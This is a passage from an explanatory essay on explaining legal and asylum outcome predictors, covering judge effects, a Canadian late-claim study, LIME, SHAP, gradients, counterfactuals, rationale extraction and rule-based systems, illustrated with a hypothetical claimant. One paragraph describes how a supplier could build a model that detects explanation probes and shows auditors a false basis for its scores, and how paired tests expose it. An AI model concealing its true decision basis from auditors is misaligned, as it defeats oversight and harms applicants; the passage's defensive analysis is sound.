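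In Dunn and colleagues' data, judges granted 8.7 per cent of claims from El Salvador and 11 per cent of those from Guatemala. A model that used only nationality, with a cut-off of 0.1, would reject every Salvadoran claim and accept every Guatemalan one, even though neither percentage measures the danger applicants face. Similarly, moving Ibrahim's file to a stricter judge would lower his predicted chance of a grant without making the police at home any less likely to arrest him.

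### Turning the methods on the decision-makers

Since these models mostly describe adjudicators, they may be better suited to studying adjudicators than to assessing applicants. Dunn and colleagues suggest that judges could use the model to examine their own habits, and that legal clinics could use it to estimate a client's chances. But a clinic that took only the clients likely to win would turn away people who had been assigned to the harshest judges.

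Canada offers a recent example of research aimed at the asylum system. Under Bill C-12, which became law in March 2026, people who entered the country after 24 June 2020 and claim asylum more than a year after their first entry no longer get a hearing before the refugee tribunal. Instead, an immigration officer assesses the risk, usually on paper, and claimants cannot appeal on the merits. About 300,000 claims were pending at the end of 2025, and the government argued that genuine refugees claim promptly and that the rule would relieve pressure on the system. Critics replied that many late claimants are fleeing sexual violence or persecution over their sexuality, and need time before they can talk about it.

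Rehaag (2026) tested both arguments in *Gender, Sexual Orientation, and the One-Year Refugee Bar*. Rehaag used a language model to extract from 32,462 published decisions whether each claim was late, what it was about and whether the claimant won, then analysed the 28,852 decisions that concerned refugee determinations.

Rehaag is unusually open about the study's checks. Rehaag chose a small model that anyone can download and compared it with a much stronger one on 600 decisions. After both had screened out irrelevant cases, they disagreed about the outcome in only one of 555. They agreed about timing in 91 per cent, but the small model found only 37 of the 46 claims that the stronger one classified as late, so the study probably undercounts late claims. Rehaag then read 100 other decisions in full and judged 292 of the model's 293 answers reasonable. Only eight of those decisions involved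 late claims, so Rehaag read 25 more that the model had classified as late and disagreed with one of those classifications. Manual checking also showed that the search filter had missed some older court judgments, and Rehaag widened it.

Rehaag acknowledges two remaining weaknesses. Only one person reviewed the answers, and that reviewer knew what the study expected to find and judged whether each answer was defensible, a less strict test than whether it was correct. The comparison between models also cannot reveal mistakes that both make.

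The results partly support both sides. Among decisions with clear dates, about 88 per cent of claimants had applied within a year, as the government said. Late claims that did not involve gender or sexuality succeeded in 19 per cent of tribunal appeals, compared with 25 per cent for similar claims made on time, which fits the view that delay can indicate a weak case. But gender, sexual orientation or gender identity featured in 41.5 per cent of late claims and 31.1 per cent of timely ones. Late claims of this kind succeeded in 28 per cent of appeals, about as often as timely ones. The bar removes the appeal from all late claimants, however strong their case.

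Published decisions are not a random sample, and Rehaag did not control for country, year, legal representation or decision-maker. The study therefore shows whom a rule affects and how often reviewers overturn refusals, but it cannot show which adjudicators make the mistakes. An error by the language model does much less harm here than in a live case, where the applicant may lose their claim. If the model misreads one decision in twenty, the study's percentages may shift a little, and other researchers can find the problem in the published code and data.

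Research like this depends on access to decisions. In *Introducing the A2AJ's Canadian Legal Data*, Wallace and Rehaag (2025) complain that CanLII, Canada's free legal database, forbids bulk downloads. They built an open alternative, which supplied the decisions for the study of Bill C-12, but it cannot include decisions the state does not publish. Canada's refugee tribunal stopped publishing first-instance decisions in 2020, and the government does not publish decisions by the officers who now assess late claims. Researchers therefore cannot compare how late claimants fare when officers assess their claims on paper with how they fared at a hearing.

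## Feature attribution and counterfactual explanations

If the Home Office did use an outcome predictor, and it put Ibrahim's chance of a grant at 45 per cent, his solicitor would want to know how the tool produced that figure. Feature attribution methods assign each input a share of the model's output. A counterfactual explanation states what change in the inputs would have changed the output. Developers apply both to finished models that are too complicated for anyone to follow, so the explanations they produce are estimates and may be wrong.

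A wrong explanation can still persuade people. Researchers therefore distinguish an explanation's faithfulness (how accurately it reflects what the model computed) from its plausibility (how convincing a person finds it).

### A simple model fitted around one case

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) presents LIME, a method based on the idea that a complicated model may behave simply near a particular case. LIME is designed to work on any classifier. An auditor could run it without seeing the supplier's code, because it only requires submitting altered cases and reading the outputs.

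To explain a prediction about a text, LIME makes several thousand copies, deletes random words from each and runs the model on all of them. Copies that stay close to the original count for more. LIME then fits a linear model, in which each word adds a fixed amount to the output or subtracts one, and limits it to a handful of words so that a person can read it. Those amounts are the explanation. In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

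Σ π(z) × [f(z) − g(z)]² + Ω(g), where π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²).

Here f(z) is the original model's output for an altered copy z, and D(x, z) is the distance between z and the original text x. The width σ sets how quickly the weight π falls with distance, and Ω rules out explanations with too many words.

Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that labelled newsgroup messages as Christian or atheist with 94 per cent accuracy on held-out messages. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting", a word from the message headers, appeared in 22 per cent of the training messages, and 99 per cent of those were atheist. A legal classifier could just as easily rely on a stock phrase that officials paste only into refusals, and LIME would have a fair chance of exposing this. The best argument for LIME is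 that developers can use it to find mistakes they would miss if they looked only at a good accuracy score.

Whoever runs LIME has to choose the number of copies, the length of the explanation, the measure of distance and the width σ. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out that they must also choose whether the linear model imitates the classifier's probabilities or their log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). Fitting to probabilities gives amounts in familiar units but can produce impossible predictions, such as a 110 per cent chance. Fitting to log-odds avoids this, but the amounts no longer correspond to changes in probability. Ribeiro and colleagues also accept that no linear model will be faithful if the classifier's behaviour is highly irregular even near the case. They suggest measuring how well the linear model fits and showing users the result.

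### Shapley values and a worked example

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff fairly among players who earned it together. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built the method called SHAP on them. The inputs are the players and the model's output is the payoff. Let v(S) be the output when the program knows only the inputs in the set S and averages over the rest. If F is the set of all inputs, the share of input i is

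φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! × (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [v(S with i) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. The first bracket is the fraction of all possible orderings in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. The formula therefore adds the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change that each one makes.

Take an invented predictor with three inputs: nationality (N), the officer who has the file (J) and whether there is a corroborating document (D). Ibrahim has a letter from his party, and the predictor recommends a grant at 0.5 or above. For his case it gives these chances of a grant:

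| Inputs known | none | N | J | D | N, J | N, D | J, D | N, J, D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a grant | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.45 |

Three inputs can be added in six orders. In the order N, D, J, for example, adding nationality raises the chance from 0.40 to 0.50, adding the letter raises it to 0.65, and adding the officer lowers it to 0.45.

| Order | Change from N | Change from J | Change from D |
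|---|---|---|---|
| N, J, D | +0.10 | −0.15 | +0.10 |
| N, D, J | +0.10 | −0.20 | +0.15 |
| J, N, D | +0.05 | −0.10 | +0.10 |
| J, D, N | +0.05 | −0.10 | +0.10 |
| D, N, J | +0.15 | −0.20 | +0.10 |
| D, J, N | +0.05 | −0.10 | +0.10 |
| **Average** | **+0.083** | **−0.142** | **+0.108** |

Before rounding, the averages add up to exactly 0.05, the difference between Ibrahim's 0.45 and the general average of 0.40. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. They proved that Shapley values are the only additive shares that have it and meet two other conditions. An absent input must get a share of zero, and an input's share must not fall if the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much as before in every combination.

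LIME does not generally meet these conditions, because its designers chose its weights by rule of thumb. If a linear model gives equal weight to all eight values in the example, it attributes about +0.088 to nationality, −0.138 to the officer and +0.113 to the letter. If it counts only Ibrahim's case and the three versions that lack one input, the attributions become +0.05, −0.20 and +0.10. The officer remains the largest influence, but the size of that influence depends on a setting that Ibrahim would never see.

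### What Ibrahim could do with the shares

The officer accounts for the largest share, and averaging over officers raises the output to 0.65. For at least one officer in the data, the model must therefore output 0.65 or more with the same nationality and letter. The model predicts a refusal for Ibrahim because of the officer assigned to his file.

The applicant cannot choose his nationality or the officer who decides his claim, and the letter already counts in his favour. A share of +0.108 for one document does not mean a second would add the same amount. His solicitor could ask for another official to read the file, or for this officer's grant rate in comparable claims. The department might answer that it gives this officer the weakest claims, and the shares alone could not disprove that.

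The judge at a full appeal would decide on the evidence and have little use for the attribution shares. They would be more useful to an inspector, because a large share for the same officer in case after case is a reason to examine how that officer decides. The department could also remove the officer from the predictor's inputs. This would stop the forecast from depending directly on the officer's habits, but it wouldn't change how the officer decides.

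Another limitation is that the shares explain why Ibrahim scored 0.45 when the average is 0.40, while he wants to know why he fell short of 0.5. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) describes a procedure from the US bank Wells Fargo that comes closer to answering his question. US lenders must give rejected applicants the "principal reasons" for the decision. The procedure takes the difference between the applicant's score and that of an approved reference profile, uses Shapley values to divide it among the factors, and reports the largest ones. A lender can use a typical successful borrower as the reference. For an asylum claim, someone would have to choose which successful claimant to compare Ibrahim with, and a different choice would give him different reasons.

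### Gradients through a text

Three inputs give eight combinations to try, but 30 give more than a billion, and an interview transcript contains thousands of words, so SHAP tries only a sample. *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026) describes how SHAP masks some of a text's tokens (words or parts of words) and records how the output changes. The paper also measures and corrects faults in how SHAP and LIME results appear in right-to-left languages, a practical problem for anyone showing an Arabic or Persian speaker which of their words affected the output.

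Gradient methods need less computation, but they require access to the model's internals. A neural network turns each word into a list of numbers, and the gradient measures how fast the output changes when one of these numbers changes slightly. The gradient alone can mislead. If two contradictions have already pushed the chance of refusal close to its maximum, a small change to either may have no effect, so both would get a score near zero.

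Integrated Gradients, a widely used refinement, deals with this by starting from a neutral baseline b, such as a blank text, and moving to the real text x in small steps. The score for input number i is

(xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(b + α(x − b)) / ∂xᵢ dα.

The integral averages the gradient along the whole path, including the early part where the contradictions still affected the output. A word's score is the sum of the scores for the numbers that represent it. The developer has to choose the baseline, and no text is truly neutral. A row of blanks, a row of masks and an average of all words can each give different scores.

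*Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) compared several explanation methods on text. SHAP and a closely related method did best in its tests, followed by gradient methods. Attention weights, which control how a language model passes information between words, did notably worse when used alone. The drawback of SHAP is that it has to run the model many times to explain one output.

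*From Arraignment to Resolution* (2026) applied Integrated Gradients to a model that predicts how US criminal cases end. Clerks' notes had a mean attribution score of about 111, compared with 42 for case details and 19 for earlier charges. The researchers also removed inputs and measured the effect, which again ranked the notes first. They conclude that the model relies more on legally relevant content than on demographic attributes. The agreement between the two methods is good evidence that the notes matter, but weaker evidence that the model uses them properly, because a score for a whole block of text does not show which words counted, and the notes might hint at a defendant's background or at the outcome itself.

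### The smallest change that flips the output

A counterfactual search looks for the nearest case that the model would have treated differently. For a predicted refusal with a cut-off of 0.5, it solves

minimise D(x, x′) over x′ in A, subject to f(x′) ≥ 0.5.

Here x is the applicant's case, x′ is an altered version, D measures how far apart they are, and A is the set of changes the developer allows. Like LIME, the search needs only the model's outputs. It returns an easily understood sentence, such as "with a bank balance of £3,000 instead of £2,000, the score would have passed". The EU's highest court has discussed such information as a way to explain automated decisions.

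The choice of D and A largely determines the answer. In *Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models*, Carrillo, Cantú and colleagues (2021) list difficulties they met in explaining scores that governments use to direct benefits to poor households. There is no obvious scale for comparing a year of schooling with a tin roof. When a model has many inputs, even the nearest real household may be quite unlike the one being explained. Finding the closest change can also take an impractical amount of computing, and the result may be a household that could not exist or one for which the model is unreliable.

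*Explainable Machine Learning for Public Policy* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2020) adds that the change must be one the person can make. Someone can reduce a debt, for example, but cannot become ten years younger. Ibrahim's cousin might save more money and apply again for her visa. Learning that a longer detention would have raised his score would not help Ibrahim, because he cannot change what the police did and could act on the advice only by lying. But the paper also says that explanations should help people find and dispute inaccurate data. Telling Ibrahim that the output would have been different if the two arrest dates had matched would point him to the calendar mistake.

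An explanation may give a true reason for a refusal and still be of little help to the applicant. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026), Arunkumar V describes a family that applies for US public housing but has assets above the limit and owns a suitable home, either of which is enough to exclude them. A language model correctly explained that their assets were too high. If the family spent the money and reapplied, they would be refused again because of the home.

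Arunkumar V tested 20 language models on seven sets of exact rules, including those for US food assistance, public housing and student aid. A model passed if changing the facts cited in its explanation could reverse the refusal. When several reasons applied, the strongest commercial models passed in 92 to 99 per cent of cases and the smallest open ones in 23 to 70 per cent. With four or more independent reasons, even the strongest averaged only 84 per cent. Checking that the stated reasons were true was almost useless for spotting the failures. When 13 of the models wrote directly to the applicant, following their advice exactly worked in 8 to 56 per cent of cases. Telling the models to name every rule that applied helped most of the weaker ones considerably.

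An asylum refusal can also rest on several grounds. A letter might reject Ibrahim's account of his arrest because of the dates and add that, even if he was arrested, the police no longer look for students like him. Resolving the calendar confusion would remove only the first ground. Arunkumar V could compute the correct answer because the rules were exact. The same may be possible for a visa checklist, but not for a judgment about credibility. The research also suggests that honest advice will sometimes be that nothing can be done. In 45 to 86 per cent of the possible benefit refusals with several grounds, depending on the programme, there was nothing the applicant could reasonably change.

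### Three asylum experts and three case files

The Danish study *SIDU-TXT* showed such explanations to people who know asylum law. Its researchers trained a convolutional neural network, which looks for short patterns of words, to sort Danish appeal files from 1995 to 2021 into grants and refusals. They used 80 per cent of the files for training, 10 per cent for tuning and 10 per cent for testing, and penalised some errors more than others to compensate for the shortage of grants. The network had an overall precision of 82.9 per cent and recall of 85.2 per cent. If the recall figure weights grants and refusals by their numbers, it equals accuracy. Predicting refusal in every case would then have scored about 84.7 per cent, so the network may have learned little about which claims succeed.

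The researchers compared LIME, Grad-CAM and their own method, SIDU-TXT, each of which colours the words of a file by importance. Grad-CAM uses gradients at the network's last pattern-detecting layer. SIDU-TXT takes each group of words that this layer picked out, blanks the rest of the text and runs the network again. A group scores highly if the output stays close to the output for the full text and differs from the outputs for other groups. The ten highest-scoring groups determine the colours.

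SIDU-TXT, Grad-CAM and LIME were first tested on film reviews, using a separate network that classified each review as favourable or unfavourable. A deletion test removes words in order of their supposed importance and measures how fast the network's output falls. An insertion test starts with no words and adds them back. Over 100 reviews, SIDU-TXT did best on both tests, with a deletion score of 0.15 (lower is better) against 0.21 for Grad-CAM and 0.24 for LIME. It also best matched the sentences that four people had marked as important in 50 reviews.

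For the asylum files, the researchers recruited three experts with both academic and practical experience. Each saw heatmaps for three files, which averaged about 5,000 words. The heatmaps appeared in random order, and the experts did not know which method had produced each one. They judged how well each heatmap explained the prediction and whether it highlighted legally relevant details, such as the grounds of the claim, the applicant's characteristics and the credibility of the evidence.

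SIDU-TXT performed better than Grad-CAM and LIME on film reviews but lost its lead on Danish asylum cases. It highlighted the motive for the claim, the travel route and characteristics such as religion and ethnicity, but sometimes missed documents that supported the applicant's account. Grad-CAM covered the facts and evidence more fully, including medical assessments and the order of events, but also highlighted many irrelevant and common words. LIME mostly highlighted common words, although it caught a few points about credibility. The researchers concluded that none of the methods was good enough for real use. They suggest that the film-review network benefited from word representations learned from a large body of English, while nothing comparable existed for Danish asylum law.

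The experts may also have been unimpressed because the network itself was poor. They were judging plausibility, and a faithful explanation of a poor model should look implausible. If the network relied on common words, LIME was right to highlight them. The researchers ran no deletion test on the asylum files, so it is unclear whether the fault lay in the explanations or the network. Three files are also too few to rank the methods. Experts were similarly unimpressed when researchers extracted whole passages from human rights cases, according to *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026).

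Some of the same researchers have since studied credibility assessment. In *LLMs as annotators of credibility assessment in Danish asylum decisions*, Humblot-Renaux, Jahromi and colleagues (2026) had two experts label 273 published decisions by whether the appeals board believed the applicant, disbelieved them or did not assess their credibility. In 41.5 per cent of decisions, the outcome either contradicted the credibility finding or came without one. An explanation of a predicted refusal is therefore weak evidence of whether the board would believe the applicant.

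They then asked language models to apply the same labels. The best 15 combinations of model and prompt scored between 84 and 95 per cent on a measure that combines precision and recall, and a majority vote among them was right in 96 per cent of 200 test decisions. But every combination made at least one mistake that an expert called unacceptable. Some models also wrote out their reasoning, which the researchers left for future study. According to the University of Copenhagen's *XAI-CRED* page, a larger project runs until 2029 and aims to use about 16,000 full case files to produce explanations that are meaningful to asylum experts.

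### How an attribution can go wrong

Correlated inputs cause problems for most of these methods. Suppose everyone from one country speaks a language that nobody else speaks, and a model uses nationality but ignores language. Its average output is 0.40, and it gives people from that country 0.30. If SHAP replaces each input independently, it assigns −0.10 to nationality and zero to language for someone from that country. This correctly describes the model, but SHAP has to run the model on data for people who don't exist, such as speakers of the language from other countries. If SHAP keeps the inputs in realistic combinations, it assigns −0.05 to each, because nationality can be inferred from language. An auditor would then conclude that language affected the score, although the model never used it.

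Lundberg and Lee define SHAP using realistic combinations of input values, but allow programs to assume that inputs are independent because this makes the calculation easier. Carrillo and colleagues regard impossible combinations as a serious problem for LIME and a moderate one for SHAP. In their survey data, some questions were only for adults, so changing inputs carelessly could create a child with an employment history. They recommend drawing replacement values from real households and changing closely related inputs together, although this takes more computation.

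Results can also be unstable. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) traces part of LIME's uncertainty to its random sampling, since a second run draws different copies and may highlight different words. Fixing the random numbers makes the answer repeatable but no more accurate. It would be more honest to run the method many times and report how much the shares vary. With language models, results also depend on the prompt's wording. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found that changing the prompt could alter the label for an individual decision more than changing the model did, so an explanation produced under one prompt may not apply under another.

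A supplier might manipulate explanations to hide how its model scores applicants. Hall, Gill and Schmidt (2019), in *Proposed Guidelines for the Responsible Use of Explainable Machine Learning*, warn that explanation methods can provide cover for harmful models and that people can manipulate LIME. This is possible because LIME and SHAP test a model on altered, often unrealistic copies of an application, which a model can be built to detect. For example, a model could score real applications by religion and the altered copies by travel history. The explanation would then show travel history, not religion, as the basis for every applicant's score.

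Pairs of realistic applications that differ only in religion would reveal this model's reliance on religion, because the model could not distinguish them from real applications. *Digital Gatekeepers* (2025) used a similar approach, varying the attributes of imaginary immigrants and asking language models whom to admit. Compared with joining family, fleeing persecution raised the chance of admission by about 15.6 percentage points with GPT-4 and 11.6 among human participants. Both also favoured people with more education and professional jobs. The paper cites the resemblance as support for using such models in immigration. For asylum, it is evidence against using them, because education is not part of the refugee definition. The figures are also averages, so they cannot explain the result for any one person.

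### Testing an explanation against the model

Defenders of attribution can reply that anyone with access to the model can check attribution results, so people should not have to take them on trust. Deleting the words that an explanation marks as important should change the output. Shanklin and colleagues set out three such tests. Let s(x) be the model's score for the output being explained, such as the probability of refusal, and let R be the words that the explanation marks as important.

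- Comprehensiveness is s(x) − s(x without R). A large value means that the model needed those words.
- Sufficiency is s(x) − s(only R). A small value means that those words are enough by themselves.
- Infidelity applies to numerical shares. It makes many changes to the input, compares the effect that the shares predict with the actual effect, and averages the squared differences. Smaller is better.

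Sufficiency and comprehensiveness tests can rank explanations differently even when both measure the model correctly. Suppose a transcript mentions Ibrahim's conflicting dates twice and his missing passport once, and a model gives a 0.9 chance of refusal. Either mention of the dates alone gives 0.8, as do both together, while the passport alone gives 0.6. The first mention of the dates therefore scores better than the passport on sufficiency, with a loss of 0.1 compared with 0.3. The passport scores better on comprehensiveness, because deleting it lowers the chance by 0.1, whereas deleting one mention of the dates leaves the other in place and the chance unchanged.

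Shanklin and colleagues prove that any two of the three tests can rank a pair of explanations in opposite orders. They think researchers who conclude that such measures are too unreliable for real use go too far. In their view, highlighting has no definite meaning until somebody specifies one, and each test checks a different claim about the highlighted words. The choice of test should depend on the purpose of the explanation. If a department tells Ibrahim "we would not have refused you without this passage", its explanation should have to pass the comprehensiveness test. That test would also show him that correcting only one mention of the dates would not help.

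Deleting text from a transcript also creates an artificial case, and the model may react to the gaps themselves. Comparing explanations with human judgment avoids this problem but measures only how plausible the explanations seem to people. *Rule of Thumb* (2026) compared SHAP, LIME, Integrated Gradients and a new method with passages that people had marked in court cases. Because the marked passages explained the true outcome, the researchers excluded every case that the model had got wrong. This was sensible for their purpose, but it removed the cases in which a refused applicant most needs a good explanation.

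Hall and colleagues advise against relying on these methods alone. For decisions that alter people's lives, they recommend models that people can read directly, such as a short list of rules or a small decision tree, with attribution as an additional check. The usual objection is that simple models are less accurate. Carrillo and colleagues found a substantial loss of accuracy when they estimated household poverty, where a better model can bring benefits to many more poor families. This objection is weaker for asylum predictors, because their accuracy measures only agreement with past officials. But a short list of rules could not summarise interviews, so the objection is stronger for language models used for that task.

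## Rationales, precedents and rules as explanations

Feature attribution produces a list of weighted words from a finished model, and a lawyer then has to work out whether the list amounts to a reason. Some researchers instead build systems whose output already resembles legal reasoning, such as a passage from the file, an argument from an earlier case or a rule applied to the facts. Many of their experiments use judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, which decides whether European states have violated the European Convention on Human Rights. The judgments are public and set out the facts in numbered paragraphs.

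### Selecting paragraphs, then predicting from them

A rationale is the set of passages that a model marks as the basis for its output. *Paragraph-level Rationale Extraction through Regularization* (Chalkidis, Fergadiotis and colleagues, 2021) describes a model trained to choose its rationale before making a prediction. One part of the model gives every paragraph a score between 0 and 1, and another part predicts using only the paragraphs that score above 0.5.

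Without some penalty, the model could simply keep everything. In simplified form, training minimises

L = L(prediction) + λ₁ × |T − (1/N) Σ zᵢ| + λ₂ × L(random).

Here N is the number of paragraphs, zᵢ is 1 if the model keeps paragraph i and 0 otherwise, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the weight of each penalty. L(prediction) is small when the kept paragraphs are enough for a correct prediction. The middle term grows as the share of paragraphs kept moves away from a target T, which the researchers set at 30 per cent. L(random) is small when the kept paragraphs lead to better predictions than a random selection. If Ibrahim's account had 40 paragraphs, the model would keep about 12, and his solicitor could read them in a few minutes.

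The model had to predict which articles of the Convention the applicant accused the state of violating, which is easier than predicting who wins. It scored 72.8 out of 100 with the whole text, 70.5 with only the kept paragraphs and 55.9 with only the discarded ones, on a measure that penalises both missed and false predictions. The rationale therefore contained most of the information the model needed, although the discarded paragraphs were still informative.

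A lawyer also marked the paragraphs that supported the allegations in 50 cases. For each case, the researchers compared these with the same number of the model's top-ranked paragraphs. On average, 53.6 per cent matched, against 35.1 per cent for random paragraphs. Some mismatches are harmless, because the lawyer marked every relevant paragraph but thought that a few could be enough to justify an allegation. Others are more worrying, because the model tended to treat references to health problems and medical examinations as support for a torture complaint, even without concrete evidence. An asylum tool that did the same might highlight a routine health check at a reception centre.

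Predicting only from selected paragraphs is a weak guarantee of faithfulness. The model uses the other paragraphs when it encodes each one, so Chalkidis and colleagues accept that discarded text probably still has some influence. A rationale also doesn't show how the passages led to the prediction. If a model kept the paragraphs with Ibrahim's two arrest dates, his solicitor could not tell whether it had treated them as a contradiction.

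### Clues with no legal meaning

Santosh, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases*, found that some models owed much of their success to the way court staff lay out documents. In one widely used dataset, the word "represented" appeared in 68 per cent of the training cases labelled "no violation" and 17 per cent of those labelled "violation". Nearly three-quarters of the "no violation" cases were inadmissible, dismissed on formal or procedural grounds without the Court examining the merits. The facts in these inadmissible cases almost always open with a sentence giving the applicant's name, nationality and lawyer. Other judgments put that information in a section that the dataset leaves out.

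Inserting "represented" into the facts of a case with a violation could reverse the model's prediction. Paragraph numbers also indicated the outcome, because they start lower in inadmissible cases. When the researchers removed the numbers from the test cases, the model's score fell from 81 to 51.

To correct this, they used small decision trees to find the most predictive words and asked an expert on the Court to pick out those with no legal relevance. They then trained the model against additional networks whose task was to detect those words, the length of the text and the accused state from the model's internal representation of a case. The main model learned to make these features hard to detect while still predicting the outcome.

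Across four prediction tasks, the share of the model's top paragraphs that matched an expert's choice rose from 30–41 per cent to 34–46 per cent. Random selection scored 28–37 per cent. Prediction scores barely changed, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would not have noticed this increase.

A department would need to adapt this method for asylum. The expert's list of irrelevant words included "religious", because the word alone does not decide any issue in the Court's reasoning, and the training also hid which state the applicant had accused. Both religion and the country involved can be central to a refugee claim, so refugee lawyers would need to draw up a different list.

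### How far lawyers agree with one another

All these scores treat one lawyer's markings as the right answer. Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2023), in *From Dissonance to Insights*, tested that assumption by asking two human rights lawyers to mark the words that supported their view of whether the state had violated a given article. The lawyers did this for 76 combinations of case and article. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

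κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The lawyers' average kappa was 0.24. In the average case of 2,764 words, one lawyer marked 485 words and the other 373. A kappa of 0.24 therefore means that they both marked only about 150 words, compared with about 65 expected by chance.

The models' agreement with the lawyers was lower still, at about 0.09 to 0.12. A model that matched one lawyer perfectly would score only 0.24 against the other, so 0.24 is a fairer benchmark than 1. Models that were also given the text of the relevant article predicted outcomes better, but their agreement with the lawyers hardly improved.

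Part of the disagreement came from a vague question. Agreement averaged 0.15 on the right to a fair trial, which has many separate parts, and 0.26 on other articles. It fell to 0.09 for allegations that were missing from the Court's database and were often secondary complaints. Asking which passages bear on whether the police still want Ibrahim should therefore produce more agreement than asking which passages explain his refusal. The study had only two lawyers, so it cannot establish how much a more specific question would increase agreement. Two lawyers may also mark the same sentence for opposite reasons.

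Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, avoided the need for identical markings by giving a legal expert only the extracted passages from ten cases and asking whether these supported a violation and were sufficient to establish one. They compared two methods of extracting rationales from an already trained classifier, MaRC and ISR. The MaRC rationales failed both tests in seven cases, and the ISR rationales failed both in nine. Many were fragments such as "stated that, based".

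MaRC nevertheless did well on the automatic tests of faithfulness. It scored 0.61 for sufficiency and 0.78 for comprehensiveness, compared with 0.25 and 0.45 for random words (in the versions used, higher is better for both measures). A rationale can evidently be good enough for the classifier but useless to a person. A second expert, who marked whole passages by hand, used fewer words than MaRC and produced far more convincing rationales. Ten cases are too few to estimate a precise failure rate, but the fragments are a reason not to give such output to an applicant.

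Namazov and colleagues also asked three language models to judge the rationales in the expert's place. The best result was a kappa of 0.40, with a margin of error from 0.05 to 0.71. Those models are much weaker than current ones, so the result is poor evidence of what language models can do now.

### Arguing from earlier cases

Long before these experiments, researchers had programmed legal arguments directly. HYPO, developed in the 1980s, and its successor CATO dealt with American disputes over trade secrets. Lawyers or researchers first decide which facts matter and code each case as a set of factors, each favouring one side. CATO has 26 factors, such as "took security measures", which favours the owner of the secret, and "disclosed the information to outsiders", which favours the other party.

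Bench-Capon (2021), in *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions*, describes how CATO builds an argument in three steps. Applied to an asylum claim, they might run as follows:

1. The program cites the successful claim that shares the most factors with Ibrahim's. That claimant had also been detained for political activity and had also given conflicting dates.
2. For the other side, it points out that the earlier claimant had a medical report and Ibrahim does not. It could instead cite a refused claim that resembles Ibrahim's at least as closely.
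3. For Ibrahim, it replies that the letter from his party can take the place of the medical report, because both corroborate the detention.

The argument itself is the explanation, and a lawyer can challenge any step. But Bench-Capon warns that a program that ignores the structure of the law will also produce replies that make no sense. For example, it might offer the party letter in reply to the point that Ibrahim could live safely in another city. He proposes grouping factors by issue and allowing a reply only within the same issue. This also makes more precedents usable, because a case that a claimant lost because he could have moved to another city may still be a helpful precedent on conflicting dates.

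Another advantage of precedents over training data is that they are selected. According to *Explainable AI Tools for Legal Reasoning about Cases* (Collenette, Atkinson and Bench-Capon, 2023), British law reports include fewer than 2 per cent of judgments each year, mostly from the higher courts. A program that argues from selected precedents avoids a problem with classifiers trained on every decision, which learn the habits of every judge, including the harshest. However, the program's results depend on who selects the precedents.

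### Ibrahim's claim as a set of rules

The ANGELIC method, developed at the University of Liverpool, combines factors with explicit rules. *ANGELIC II* (Atkinson and Bench-Capon, 2023) describes a tree with the outcome at the top, issues below it and factors at the bottom. Every issue has a short list of rules in order of priority. The program applies the first rule whose conditions hold, and the last rule is a default, so there is always a result. Each rule also records the statute or case it came from.

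A much simplified model of a refugee claim might look like this. It leaves out, for example, the rules that exclude war criminals.

| Issue | Rules, in order |
|---|---|
| Refugee | Yes, if there is a risk and a Convention ground, but no state protection and no internal relocation. Otherwise no. |
| Risk | Yes, if the arrest is accepted and the police pursue people they have detained before. Yes, if the state persecutes all known members of the party. Otherwise no. |
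| Arrest accepted | Yes, if the account is credible. Otherwise no. |
| Convention ground | Yes, if the harm would be because of a political opinion. Otherwise no. |
| State protection | No, if the state is the persecutor. Yes, if the authorities are able and willing to protect him. Otherwise no. |
| Internal relocation | No, if the persecutor can find him anywhere in the country. Yes, if another region is safe and he could reasonably live there. Otherwise no. |

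Suppose the caseworker finds Ibrahim credible, and country information shows that a national police force pursues former detainees because of their politics. The program treats the arrest, the risk and the Convention ground as established. It rules out state protection because the police are the persecutors, and internal relocation because they operate throughout the country. It therefore classifies Ibrahim as a refugee, and the list of rules applied completely explains how it reached that result.

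If the caseworker answers "no" to credibility, the program rejects the claimed arrest. It then finds no risk and refuses the claim, whatever the answers on the other issues, unless the state persecutes all known party members. Changing that answer and rerunning the rules gives an exact counterfactual explanation, which none of the methods for opaque models can guarantee.

Rules can also apply different standards of proof to different issues, which *Context Graphs for Legal Reasoning and Argumentation* (2020) describes as an advantage of rule-based systems. A British version could require proof that the arrest more likely than not took place, but only a "real risk" of future harm. Rules are also easier to update. If a coup made all party members targets, an expert could find and change the entry on party membership the same day, whereas a predictor could be updated only after new decisions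 had been made.

### Who decides that an account is credible

The program's reasoning is clear, but the caseworker has to answer the hardest question in the case, whether Ibrahim's account is credible, and enter the answer into the program. The trace shows that he lost because his account was judged not credible, but not why the caseworker disbelieved him.

Atkinson and Bench-Capon describe four ways to assign a factor. The simplest is to ask the user directly, which here leaves the whole problem to the caseworker. Another is to place the case on a scale with a threshold. A scale for discrepancies might run from "none" through "explained" and "minor" to "serious", but the caseworker would still have to decide whether the different calendar explains Ibrahim's two dates.

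A program can also add up several scores. Suppose it uses scores from 0 to 5 for consistency and detail, counts consistency twice and requires a total of at least 9. With 2 for consistency and 4 for detail, Ibrahim gets 8 and fails. If another caseworker gave him 3 for consistency, he would get 10 and pass. British guidance supplies no such weights, so the total is less precise than it looks.

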